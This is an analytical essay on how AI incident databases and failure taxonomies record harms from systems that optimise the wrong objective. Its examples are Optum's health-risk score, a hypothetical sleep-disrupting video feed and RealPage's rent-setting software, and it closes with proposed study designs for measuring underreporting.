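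Like the insomnia, the scandal lasted for years and affected many people, but each family had received an accusation that somebody could find in a file. Under the current rules, an algorithmic decision can become an incident when it affects an identifiable person or cohort. A slow harm can therefore qualify if it leaves a record of individual decisions, as harm from a badly chosen objective might in hiring, lending or welfare. A video feed also makes thousands of decisions about individuals each day, but none of them looks like a refusal or an accusation.

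The rules also cover harm to social systems. Paeth and colleagues write that the AIID chooses to include harms spread across society, even when they may not be visible in any one person. Their example is Incident 348, in which YouTube reportedly recommended more election fraud content to people who already doubted the result. They concede that it is unclear whether any recipient was directly harmed, and argue that the danger lies in polarised political debate.

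Incident 348 appears to conflict with the 2026 rule on aggregate studies, because its central claim is a difference between groups of users. One could reconcile them by treating the recommendations around one election as a bounded episode, or the editors may have become stricter. The current rules apply by default to new records and records that editors are actively revising, so an older incident can stay even if a similar submission would now be classified as an issue.

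Facebook's adoption of "meaningful social interactions" might qualify in the same way, because it had a known start and the reported damage was to political debate. The insomnia study would be harder to include, because the harm was to some individuals rather than to society as a whole, and the editor would again ask who they were.

A class action could also get the harm into the database, since Atherton and McGregor accept that one may reveal an ongoing incident. If Keller's lawyers sued on behalf of all users with insomnia and attached the university's study, the editor who had rejected a rate might accept a bounded group of claimants, even though the evidence about the other users would be no better than before.

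### "Sudden" events and "circumstances"

The AIAAIC Repository's definition seems even less likely to cover slow harm. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, quote it as "a sudden known or unknown event (or 'trigger') that becomes public". The event must also take the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. A rise in insomnia over several months would count as a loss but not as a sudden event.

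In practice the AIAAIC has been more flexible. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that its incidents included Adobe training its Firefly image model on competitors' images and OpenAI collecting YouTube material to train GPT-4. Training a model is hardly a sudden event, although the public may learn of it suddenly. They concluded that decisions about what qualified as an incident were inconsistent. The AIAAIC also records issues separately from incidents, and had 411 issues by September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

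Li and colleagues studied 499 generative AI incidents from the AIID and the AIAAIC. They warn that harms without a single precipitating event are unlikely to appear in either database. This may have affected one of their main results, that most of the incidents hurt people who were not using the AI system, often because someone else had made a deepfake of them. Slow harms such as psychological addiction, isolation and loss of critical thinking may fall mostly on users. If the databases recorded these harms as readily as deepfakes, users could make up a larger share of the people harmed.

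The OECD's definition covers harm to groups and harm from systems that work as designed. It also applies to any "event, circumstance or series of events", whereas an earlier version, which Agarwal and Nene quote, mentioned only an event. A ranking that keeps disturbing people's sleep could plausibly count as a "circumstance". The university's study would then describe an incident under the OECD's definition, even though the AIID would call it an issue.

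The OECD's other category, the hazard, covers cases that could plausibly lead to harm but have not yet done so. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* contrasts this potential harm with a risk that has materialised. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues planned to align the AIID's issues with OECD hazards. That would suit the altered street signs, but it would misclassify the insomnia study by treating harm that has already happened as potential harm.

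### How the OECD's monitor groups the news

A broad definition of an incident helps only if the harm is checked against it. In the OECD's monitor, AIM, that depends on how software handles clusters of news articles, which the OECD calls events.

A small language model discards clusters of articles that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest. The models then classify each article separately, and the most common label can override the cluster's original label. If two out of three articles about the insomnia study said that the app "could" damage sleep, the cluster might be labelled a hazard, even if the study had found actual damage.

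The software runs daily on events that are one to four days old. It adds new articles to an event for four days, which suits a crash or an outage because most of the coverage appears quickly. According to the OECD, later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event".

With the video app, the study might appear in March, a regulator might open an inquiry in October, and Keller might sue the following year. AIM could record these as three events, although they all concern one ranking change.

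A further step partly corrects for this. The software compares the summary of each new event with those already in AIM, picks out the ten most similar, and uses a language model to judge whether any of these events belong together. The OECD gives no time limit for this comparison, so a later lawsuit could in principle be grouped with an earlier study. But the software writes an event's summary from three articles when it adds the event. Summaries of a sleep study and a teacher's dismissal might not look much alike.

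The OECD plans to accept public submissions and to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. These could help with slow harms, since a single ruling often covers several years of conduct. For now, the monitor depends on journalists identifying something as a harm. Software like the monitor's would probably have classed Facebook's January 2018 announcement as unrelated. The 2021 articles about the internal documents would then have been recorded as a new event, with no earlier one to link them to.

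## How failure taxonomies label a wrong objective

Researchers seldom read every report in an incident database. They filter by labels, which annotators choose from a taxonomy, a list of categories for attributes such as the type of harm, the kind of system and the cause of the failure. If no category covers systems that worked but had the wrong objective, annotators must file proxy optimisation failures under another category, and researchers who count causes will miss them.

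Incident 124 in the AI Incident Database (AIID) is a good test case. A large hospital used software from Optum to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted what each patient would cost, as a proxy for how much care they needed. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software underestimated how much care Black patients needed. According to a press report that the AIID links to the case, it still predicted costs reasonably well for both groups, which is what its developers had built it to do.

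### Labels for causes

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy deals most directly with technical causes. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes its three linked sets of labels, which cover what a system was meant to do, how its developers built it and what technical fault led to the harm.

An annotator starts with the goal, which news reports nearly always reveal. She then uses earlier incidents with the same goal, together with expert knowledge, to infer the likely methods and then the likely causes. She marks each label "known" if it almost certainly applies or "potential" if it probably does, and attaches the passage that supports it.

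Annotators have to infer causes because news reports rarely contain technical details, and outsiders seldom know exactly what caused an incident. Pittaras and McGregor's annotators assigned an average of 3.8 causes per incident in the first 41 incidents they worked through. Across all three sets, 51% of the labels were only "potential".

The table lists the most common causes in a 9 July 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page. "Generalization failure" broadly means a system performs badly in situations unlike those in its training data.

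| Known cause | Incidents | Potential cause | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization failure | 68 | Limited dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 | Distributional bias | 25 |
| Lack of transparency | 42 | Generalization failure | 24 |
| Distributional bias | 39 | Incomplete data attribute capture | 20 |
| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

GMF's label for a wrong objective is "Misaligned Objective". Annotators listed it as one of five potential causes of *Incident 1*, in which YouTube Kids showed children disturbing videos. The three known causes were tuning issues, adversarial data and a lack of adversarial robustness. A researcher who filtered by known causes would therefore learn that people had gamed the system, but not that its objective might have been at fault.

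The GMF page lists only the five most common labels in each field, and "Misaligned Objective" is not among them. That label can therefore apply to at most 36 incidents as a known cause and 15 as a potential one.

The goal labels cannot make up for this, because they describe a task rather than the quantity a system maximises. The most common known goals are autonomous driving (37 incidents), face recognition (24), chatbot (18), content recommendation (16) and automated content curation (15). The video app from the earlier example would count as "content recommendation" whether its engineers had trained the ranking to increase watch time or the number of users who were glad the next morning that they had watched.

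The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, used broader categories in its first taxonomy. It applied them to 100 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID). The database's *CSETv0* page, in a copy from 6 July 2026, gives these counts for causes within the AI system. An incident could have more than one cause.

- Specification (45 incidents): the system's behaviour did not match the true intentions of its designer, operator or someone similar.
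- Robustness (35): the system operated unsafely because of its environment or inputs.
- Assurance (16): nobody could adequately monitor or control the system while it was running.
- Unknown or unclear (22).

The first category can include ordinary programming errors as well as wrong objectives, so the 45 incidents are not a count of proxy optimisation failures.

Whether the category fits also depends on what people intended. It fits well if the hospital wanted to find the sickest patients and got the most expensive ones. The video app is harder to classify because the ranking failed to match its managers' intentions if they wanted satisfied users, but not if they simply wanted more viewing. Any description of failure as behaviour contrary to a system's intended task similarly leaves out systems that carry out a badly chosen task well.

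The first CSET taxonomy also has a field for intent. Annotators labelled 72 incidents "accident", meaning the harm arose because the system acted in an unexpected way. They labelled only four "deliberate or expected", meaning the system acted more or less as someone responsible for it expected, and the remaining 24 "unclear". The video app's ranking acted as expected, so strictly it belongs with the "deliberate or expected" incidents, although nobody meant to keep people awake.

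CSET's later report *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) separates these possibilities better, sorting incidents by six mechanisms. Three are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse of other systems, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional: AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but has harmful side effects in the setting where people use it.

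An annotator who labels an incident as integration harm can record that the system worked, but attributes the harm to the setting. The label also covers harms that need not involve a poor proxy, including two of Hoffmann's examples. Starbucks' scheduling software matched shifts to predicted customer numbers and left staff with unpredictable hours and incomes, but the company may have got exactly the savings it wanted. A gunfire detection system in Chicago sent police to so many alerts that they responded more slowly to emergency calls.

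Hoffmann also counts biased output as an AI failure, along with errors and malfunctions, which would put the health-risk score in the same category as a crash. In a random sample of 200 AIID incidents, 89 involved an AI failure, but the total does not show how many of those systems had done what their developers asked. An annotator could add integration harm as a second mechanism, since Hoffmann allows more than one.

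Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) come closer to naming the problem in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. They reviewed 283 cases from the AIAAIC Repository in which a technology failure had caused harm, and grouped the failures into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and communication failures. A wrong objective could fit either of the first two groups.

Some tasks are impossible in practice because no accessible data measure the real goal, so developers fall back on inappropriate proxies. Raji and colleagues give predictive policing as an example, because accurate data on when and where all crimes happen do not exist. Other cases are design failures, in which engineers make an error such as choosing the wrong target variable (the quantity a model learns to predict). The health-risk score fits this category better, since researchers could measure how ill the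 patients were. But "design failure" also covers unsuitable inputs and a poor balance between false alarms and missed cases, so a reader could not tell from the label alone that the target was wrong.

### Labels for harm

Other taxonomies mainly describe who or what suffered harm. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) set out the framework behind CSET's second taxonomy. It separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, such as discrimination or psychological suffering. Harm or potential harm counts as AI harm only if it affects some entity and is directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. Hoffmann and Frase accept that a system can do harm while functioning as expected, and they deliberately do not specify how its behaviour leads to the harm.

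A wrong objective therefore does not exclude an incident, but the basic framework does not require annotators to record that the objective was wrong. In the version for the AIID, annotators look for three kinds of intangible harm: detrimental content, differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, and violations of rights or democratic norms. The health-risk score is a clear example of differential treatment.

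CSET's annotators also have to decide whether someone could potentially identify the specific entity that suffered harm. Under the instructions in the AI Incident Database, they should answer "no" if they can only characterise the harmed entities as a class or subgroup. That would be the answer for the 200,000 extra cases of insomnia in the video-app example. The hospital, by contrast, could rerun its selection with a better measure of illness and list the patients whom the original score had passed over.

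The MIT AI Incident Tracker's language model applies two taxonomies from the MIT AI Risk Repository. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system was the main cause, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has 23 subdomains grouped into seven domains, such as misinformation and malicious actors.

The causal labels for Incident 124 are "AI", "Unintentional" and "Post-deployment". Each is defensible, but together they obscure that people chose cost as the target before anyone used the software. The timing label refers to when a risk occurs, not when someone made the decision behind it. Only 2% of all incidents are labelled pre-deployment, according to a copy of the Repository's page from 10 November 2026.

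The domain taxonomy has a subdomain for AI that pursues goals in conflict with human goals or values. That subdomain could cover a bad proxy, but the record is labelled "Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation".

MIT also rates the severity of each incident in 13 categories of harm. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, this scale does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events. An annotator could rate the severity of Keller's insomnia in the previous section's invented lawsuit, but the scale cannot add up the small increase in risk across the app's 50 million users.

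### How cost became bias

The table applies all these schemes to the health-risk score. The MIT labels come from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 124* record, which also lists the GMF taxonomy but shows no GMF labels. The other labels are based on the published definitions, and another annotator might choose differently.

| Taxonomy | Label for the health-risk score | Can it record that the system worked but its objective was wrong? |
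|---|---|---|
| GMF | Distributional Bias, Misaligned Objective or both | Yes, for the objective |
| CSET's first taxonomy | Specification; deliberate or expected | Partly, but the first label also covers programming errors |
| CSET's six mechanisms | AI failure | No; integration harm covers only the first half |
| Functionality taxonomy | Design failure | Partly, as a poor choice of target variable |
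| CSET's harm taxonomy | Differential treatment by race | No |
| MIT causal taxonomy | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | No |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | Possibly, under conflicting goals |

"Bias" accurately describes the result. The researchers discovered the harm by comparing Black and white patients, and most of the headlines in the record are about race. But the label does not explain why the software treated the two groups differently, which affects how someone would try to fix it.

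Suppose two patients are equally ill. Next year one will cost $10,000 to treat, and the other will cost $6,000 because she cannot easily take time off work for appointments. Software that allocates extra care by predicted cost will favour the first patient, even if it predicts both figures perfectly. If its developers see the problem as biased data and collect more records from people like the second patient, the software may only predict her $6,000 bill more reliably. To help her, they have to make it predict illness instead of cost.

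The bias label also depends on the proxy failing more often for one group than another. If low spending hid illness equally often among Black and white patients, the hospital would still overlook sick people with low bills. But a comparison by race would show no difference, and the case might never reach the database.

Another press report linked from the AI Incident Database does give the cause. It quotes the researchers' explanation that the algorithm used cost as a proxy for need, and a letter in which New York regulators criticised its reliance on past spending. But the editors' one-sentence description of the seven reports mentions only that the software tended to underestimate Black patients' needs, and the language model's labels also omit the objective.

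### Is a separate label worth having?

The best argument for a wrong-objective label is that it would group cases with a common remedy. A researcher looking for bad proxies might now find the health-risk score under discrimination and a video feed under content recommendation, and would have to read the reports to see what they have in common. If the label were visible and widely used, she could also check whether developers had repeated a known mistake in another industry.

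However, annotators can reliably label a wrong objective only if they know what the system maximised. Incident 124 is unusual because researchers could compare the software's scores with patients' health. Hoffmann and Frase note that developers rarely publish information about how they built their systems. GMF's "potential" labels allow for this uncertainty, but they could encourage guesswork, since annotators can suspect an engagement objective behind almost any complaint about a feed.

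Annotators would also have to agree on whether an objective was wrong. CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm than about tangible harm. In one incident, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, and people could reasonably differ over whether the fans or the referee were harmed. Judging an objective, which is a question about causes, requires at least as much interpretation as judging harm. The MIT team reports that its language model agrees with the expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but this comparison does not show how often the experts agree.

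A different drawback, based on Raji and colleagues' argument, is that an annotator who recorded that the health-risk score "worked" might concede too much. A maker can defend a product that works by weighing its costs against its benefits, but has no such defence for one that does not, and the score did not work for a hospital that wanted to find its sickest patients. Raji and colleagues were also sceptical of fears about misspecified objectives, which assume that developers can get AI systems to carry out any clearly stated goal. But they were writing in 2022 about systems so intelligent that humans might lose control of them, and software can predict a hospital bill accurately without being that intelligent.

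A more modest solution would be to add a field for the quantity the system maximised or predicted, which annotators would fill in only when it appeared in a source. They would not have to decide whether the objective was wrong or whether the system had worked. For Incident 124 they could enter "predicted cost" today. For many other incidents the field would stay blank until a company or court disclosed the quantity or a document leaked.

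## What the counts can and cannot show

Better labels would help only with cases already in a database. The claim that proxy optimisation failures are underrepresented is about the missing cases, and testing it requires knowing how many of these failures happen, which nobody does.

Suppose that in one year AI systems caused 1,000 harmful malfunctions and 100 proxy optimisation failures. A database that recorded 50 of the malfunctions and five of the proxy optimisation failures would miss 95% of each, so it would not underrepresent proxy optimisation failures relative to malfunctions. If it recorded only one of the 100 proxy optimisation failures, it would underrepresent them. A researcher who sees only the entries cannot tell whether proxy optimisation failures are underrepresented, because she does not know how many of each kind occurred.

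### How large the databases are

Mengesha and colleagues report that in mid-2026 the AI Incident Database (AIID) had 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor, AIM, had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The AIID has grown since. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new incident numbers from May to July, ending at 1618, and a 21 September copy of the AIID's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page lists Incident 1697. These are serial numbers, so the total may be a little lower.

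AIM's total is less certain. Two copies of the OECD's search page from 2026 show about 18,935 and 19,565 incidents and hazards, compared with the 14,530 that Mengesha and colleagues counted. Growth may explain the difference, but the total also depends on how well the software merges duplicates. When Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 77 matches for 2025, of which three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem.

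Nobody appears to have published the share of either database that concerns recommendation, ranking, pricing or scoring systems. Researchers could estimate it for the AIID, because MIT's tracker, described in its *Harm Taxonomy*, lets users filter incidents by the system's purpose. Existing counts cover narrower groups. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 174 AIID incidents in which a big technology company had both built and run a system that harmed its users. Of these, 41 were Tesla crashes and four concerned TikTok's For You feed. In October 2025, when the AIID had 1,200 incidents, about a quarter involved deepfakes.

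Even an exact share of incidents involving recommendation systems would not show how many incidents are proxy optimisation failures, because a recommender can also crash or be manipulated, and other systems, such as chatbots, can have badly chosen objectives.

Changes in the totals are no easier to interpret. Entries can increase because systems have become more harmful, because more people use them, or because journalists have become more interested in them. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, but a theme's share can fall just because coverage of another theme has grown.

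### What researchers have learned from the entries

A small number of people submit most of the AIID's material. By mid-2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, as Mengesha and colleagues report. Richards and colleagues heard from one prolific contributor who stopped looking for more articles about an incident when the new ones added nothing interesting or time ran out. They also suspect that the number of incidents about police use of AI may partly reflect what a small team of editors chose to submit. Seven of these incidents concern ShotSpotter, a gunfire detection product.

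Li and colleagues studied 499 generative AI incidents. Two researchers read the cases and recorded who was harmed, how, and which of 14 failure modes contributed. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, about 40%, and most often involved deepfakes. These counts are good evidence about the harms that people report, but Li and colleagues think that sensational subjects such as deepfakes may be overreported.

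Li and colleagues' warning about harms with no single starting event applies to their own sample. They left out AIM partly because it defines incidents more broadly, and they chose not to guess whether, for example, an artist's copyright complaint was an early sign that human artists' work would lose its value. Their results therefore do not show that slow harms are rare.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about a larger collection, 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from AIM, 141 from the AIAAIC Repository and 47 from the AIID. The most common harm to individual children was sexualisation, with 316 incidents. The paper cautions that this ranking describes what becomes public, and that emotional dependence and subtle persuasion are probably undercounted because they rarely produce a reportable event.

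However, 79 of their incidents involved addiction or compulsive use, more than any other type of psychological harm. Slow harms can therefore get into the databases, at least when somebody sues or publishes an investigation. None of the incidents was labelled "desensitization", a change that would be hard to date.

Richards and colleagues use the AIID for a purpose that suits it better, which is to study how people and companies respond once an incident is public. They accept that its 962 incidents, as of March 2025, are not a representative sample. Editors had tagged responses to 48 of the incidents, but only five of the tagged reports were official statements that a developer or operator had volunteered. The rest were mostly comments to journalists or reactions from others, such as victims and legislators.

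They also found that a response was no more likely when it was known who was responsible. Incidents in which one organisation had both built and run the system made up 45% of the total but only 33% of those with responses. Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or run the system made up 9.4% of the total but 29% of those with responses. Most of these were deepfakes, which provoked parents and politicians to act.

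Companies usually build and run their own feeds, so this result is discouraging for anyone who expects publicity to lead to an explanation. Gaps in the database affect it less than they would affect a count of harms, because it compares recorded incidents with one another. It could still be misleading if journalists tend to ignore incidents that companies handle well.

### Checking the AIID against mandatory reports

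Self-driving cars are a rare case in which the AIID can be compared with official data. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report any collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and their total mileage every year. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the collision reports to test what one could infer from the AIID alone.

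Researchers sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "rare and mitigated", according to the level and trend of incidents. They did this once with AIID incidents and once with DMV collisions, and the phases matched in only 15.3% of months.

Some agreement would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two sets of labels, allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

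A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, given how common each label is in each set. Chance agreement here was 9.7%, so kappa was (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062. The AIID's labels gave almost no information about which phase the official data would show.

Reporting delays do not explain the mismatch. Abraham and colleagues shifted one series by up to six months in either direction and found no statistically significant correlation at any lag.

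Part of the low score comes from the method. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, so the method labelled those months "no evidenced occurrence". The DMV had at least one collision every month and never received that label, so those months could not match. The other 39 months had 13 matches, compared with about eight expected by chance. If the DMV's phases were as common in those months as in the whole period, kappa for those months alone would be about 0.15, which is higher but still poor.

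The comparison has other weaknesses. California's data on self-driving tests would not cover Tesla crashes or incidents outside the state, but the AIID series appears to include both. The paper also reports 85 months of overlap, but the dates it gives, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

Kappa also does not measure what share of collisions the AIID misses. A database that recorded one collision in ten every month could still follow the official trend closely. The low score shows that a statistical procedure cannot reliably recover the trend from these incidents.

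Abraham and colleagues, who knew the industry, did better. By reading the incident reports, they identified Waymo's arrival on California's roads in 2016, the expansion of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. But they had already worked with the DMV data, so this was not really a blind test.

Nobody can calculate a kappa for harms with no mandatory data. Abraham and colleagues also studied deepfakes, for which no official count exists. They estimated exposure from the popularity of eight deepfake tools on the software site GitHub. They found a lasting rise in risk from March 2022 under every setting they tried, but had no independent record to check this result against.

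Harm from the video app would be even harder to track. Collisions are sudden, involve a known company and interest journalists, yet the AIID's record of them is still a poor guide to the official trend. If entries about sleep doubled, the cause could be a worse ranking, more users or one successful lawsuit. Having no entries would not be evidence that the ranking was safe. Given the self-driving result, there is no reason to trust the record of slow harms without a separate check, although the result does not prove that this record is even worse.

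Mengesha and colleagues are more optimistic about measuring trends, because a bias that stays the same from year to year cancels out. If a database records one case in 100 every year, twice as many entries means twice as much harm. A constant bias is harder to assume for proxy optimisation failures, because a leaked document or a court case can suddenly reveal years of harm. Mengesha and colleagues accept that some harms are too diffuse or private for incident reports, and recommend surveys and data from the platforms instead.

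### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that these failures are underrepresented may mean any of three things.

| Claim | Main support so far | How someone could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Databases miss slow harms | Reasoning from how the databases collect cases | Compare entries with health surveys or platform data |
| Databases miss proxy optimisation failures more often than malfunctions | Inference from slow harm, company incentives and reporting rules | Look up known cases of both |
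| Databases mislabel the proxy optimisation failures they contain | Individual records, such as the health-risk score | Reread the sources behind existing records |

The claim that slow harms are missed is the best supported. Li, Jiao, Richards, Mengesha and their colleagues all make it, but their four papers are less persuasive than they might seem because all rely on the fact that news coverage favours striking events. The reasoning is sound, and the AIID's presumption against aggregate studies strengthens it. But the 79 incidents of compulsive use show that slow harms do appear, so "missed" should mean recorded late or too rarely.

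The counts do not show that databases miss proxy optimisation failures in particular. Some slow harms, such as job losses from automation, need not involve a bad proxy. Some bad proxies cause harm through separate decisions that can be dated, as the recruitment software in the earlier example would each time it rejected a good applicant. Databases also miss malfunctions. The AIID never recorded more than four self-driving incidents in a month, while the DMV recorded as many as 22 collisions.

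None of the four studies recorded whether a system had increased its proxy while the intended outcome suffered, so their counts cannot be used to compare the two kinds of failure. Jiao and colleagues define a failure mode as the manner in which a system "departs from intended function", which describes a crash better than a ranking that does what its engineers specified. The claim that proxy optimisation failures are underrepresented is plausible, because they face more obstacles to being recorded, but it is still mostly an inference.

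Mislabelling is the easiest of the three to check, because it does not require knowing the true rate of failures. Two people could take 100 existing records about systems that rank feeds, assign scores or set prices, note what each system maximised where a source reports it, and count how often the labels mention it. Few records have been labelled as involving a wrong objective so far, but that alone does not show how many should be.

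The two readers would sometimes disagree. Jiao and colleagues compared their coders' work on 150 incidents and found a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement similar to kappa) of 0.73 for categories of harm and 0.67 for failure modes. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80, so they treat their findings about failure modes as provisional.

### A study that would measure the gap

To test whether databases miss proxy optimisation failures more often than malfunctions, researchers could compile documented cases from other sources, then check whether the databases include them. These sources could include academic audits, court judgments, regulators' decisions and companies' admissions. A case would qualify only if the documents identified the proxy and showed that it had improved but the intended outcome had stagnated or worsened. The researchers should set these rules before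 searching, because a list made from memory would be full of famous cases that the databases are likely to include.

Besides an independent list of proxy optimisation failures, researchers would need a list of malfunctions from equally independent sources, such as product recalls and engineers' reports on outages. Each malfunction should resemble a case on the first list in its year, country, industry and number of people affected. Otherwise, a low capture rate for proxy optimisation failures might only reflect that more of them happened outside the English-speaking world.

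For each case, the researchers would record whether each of the AIID, the AIAAIC Repository and AIM included it, whether it was listed as an incident, an issue or a hazard, and how long after the harm began the entry appeared. They could also note whether the entry mentioned the objective, which would help assess mislabelling.

The study would not have to be large. If the databases contained 60% of the malfunctions and 30% of the proxy optimisation failures, about 40 cases on each list would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The researchers would need nearly 100 on each list to detect a difference between 60% and 40%.

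Researchers could try to roughly estimate the total number of proxy optimisation failures with capture–recapture, a method epidemiologists use when every list of cases is incomplete. Suppose an independent list had 60 of these failures, the databases had 40, and 20 were on both. The databases would then have included a third of the failures on the independent list. If they had also included a third of all such failures, the total would be 120.

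That calculation assumes that a case on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. But a scandal that attracts academics and regulators also attracts journalists, so the overlap would be too large and the estimated total too low. The study would also measure only the losses late in the funnel, after somebody had recognised and documented the harm.

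## How harms from deployed optimisers have come to light

Most cases on such an independent list would come from academic studies, newspaper investigations, leaked documents, lawsuits and audits. None of the best-known cases first came to light through an incident report from the company that built the system.

### Researchers with patient records

Academics working with a large hospital discovered the flaw in Optum's health-risk score. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) drew on data that outsiders almost never get: the software's inputs, the outcome it was built to predict, the scores it produced and what then happened to the patients.

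The researchers studied 43,539 white and 6,079 Black primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. They took each patient's costs from insurance claims, and diagnoses and test results from medical records. The hospital automatically put patients forward for extra care if their scores were in the top 3%. For other patients above the 55th percentile, it asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

At the score's threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, a gap of 26.3%. The gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions. The score looked fair when judged by cost, because Black patients in the top 5% went on to cost an average of $35,541 a year and white patients $34,059.

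To estimate how many people this affected, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation. They took the white patient just above the threshold and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A count of conditions is itself a proxy for need, since one severe illness can matter more than three mild ones. But test results also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

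The researchers then trained three models in the same way to predict different things, including total cost and the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group chosen by the cost model and 26.7% of the group chosen by the chronic-conditions model. (The simulation's 46.5% is higher partly because it used patients' actual health, which no model can know in advance.)

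However, the group chosen by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the cost model's group. A developer who compared the two on cost would have rejected the model that was better at finding sick people. The Society of Actuaries made this kind of comparison when it evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, on how accurately they predicted cost.

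The hospital had all the records it needed to find the problem, but the usual check compared predicted costs with actual costs, which did not reveal it. Patients who missed out had no reason to know that a score existed. This largely explains why nobody filed an incident report.

Doctors could have corrected the selection but did so only slightly. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among people with similar scores. If doctors had chosen the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions at each score, the share would have been 26.9%.

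Optum repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* reported that the company worked with the researchers on a fix. In a test, a new version that predicted a combination of health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The test does not show when hospitals stopped using the old version.

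Adding more inputs would not necessarily have fixed the score. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) revisits the case and shows that an extra input can worsen the choices of a model trained on a proxy. The input may help predict spending but make the model less likely to select the people who most need care.

### Journalists and rent-setting software

In October 2022, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published an investigation into YieldStar, software from the Texas company RealPage that suggests daily rents for empty flats. The software estimates how demand responds to price, partly using private data on nearby competitors' rents. Former employees said landlords accepted as many as 90% of its suggestions.

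YieldStar's objective, more revenue, was what landlords wanted. RealPage advertised that the software could help them beat the market by 3% to 7%. Before using it, many had treated full occupancy as a sign of good management. RealPage's chief executive described a client that had aimed to let 97% or 98% of its flats, but found that it earned 3% to 4% more revenue at 95%. If all that revenue was rent, its rents must have risen by at least 5% while more of its flats stood empty. From the client's point of view, occupancy had been a poor proxy for revenue, and the software replaced it with revenue itself.

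The RealPage case is not a proxy optimisation failure if the intended outcome is the landlord's, but it can still be described as one at the level of the market. Societies let landlords pursue revenue partly because competition usually forces them to offer tenants good value to get it. If software lets landlords earn more by competing less, revenue stops being a good proxy for how well they serve tenants. That description depends on whether YieldStar weakened competition, which RealPage disputed.

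ProPublica did not have the rent data that RealPage collected from its clients, so its comparisons were rough. In one Seattle neighbourhood, ten firms managed 70% of the flats, and all ten used RealPage's pricing software in at least some buildings. At one building whose owner had adopted YieldStar, rents had risen 42% since 2012, compared with an average of 33% for similar buildings nearby. One building is weak evidence, and ProPublica acknowledged that a housing shortage had also pushed up rents.

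RealPage's own figures have the opposite weakness. If most landlords in an area use the software and it raises all their rents, the market average they are compared with rises too. A building that beats the market by 3% could therefore have raised its rents by much more than it would have without YieldStar.

RealPage replied that it used aggregated data legally, that it gave more weight to a building's own supply and demand than to competitors' rents, and that the software also lowered rents when demand fell.

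Some of the most damaging facts about RealPage's rent-setting software had been public for years. Camden, an early user, saw its annual tenant turnover rise by about 15 percentage points in 2006, while its revenue grew by 7.4%. A few years later, its chief executive described this as a success to a trade magazine. He told ProPublica in 2022 that the remark "sounds awful". But the magazine was for landlords, and tenants seldom knew that software had set their rent. US antitrust officials had also examined RealPage in 2017, when it was buying its main rival, and allowed the purchase.

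After ProPublica's article, renters sued RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators. The federal government and several states filed their own suit in August 2024. According to Fortune (2024), their complaint quotes a RealPage executive who saw a "greater good in everybody succeeding" than in competing in a way that held the industry down. In January 2025 the government added six landlords to the case.

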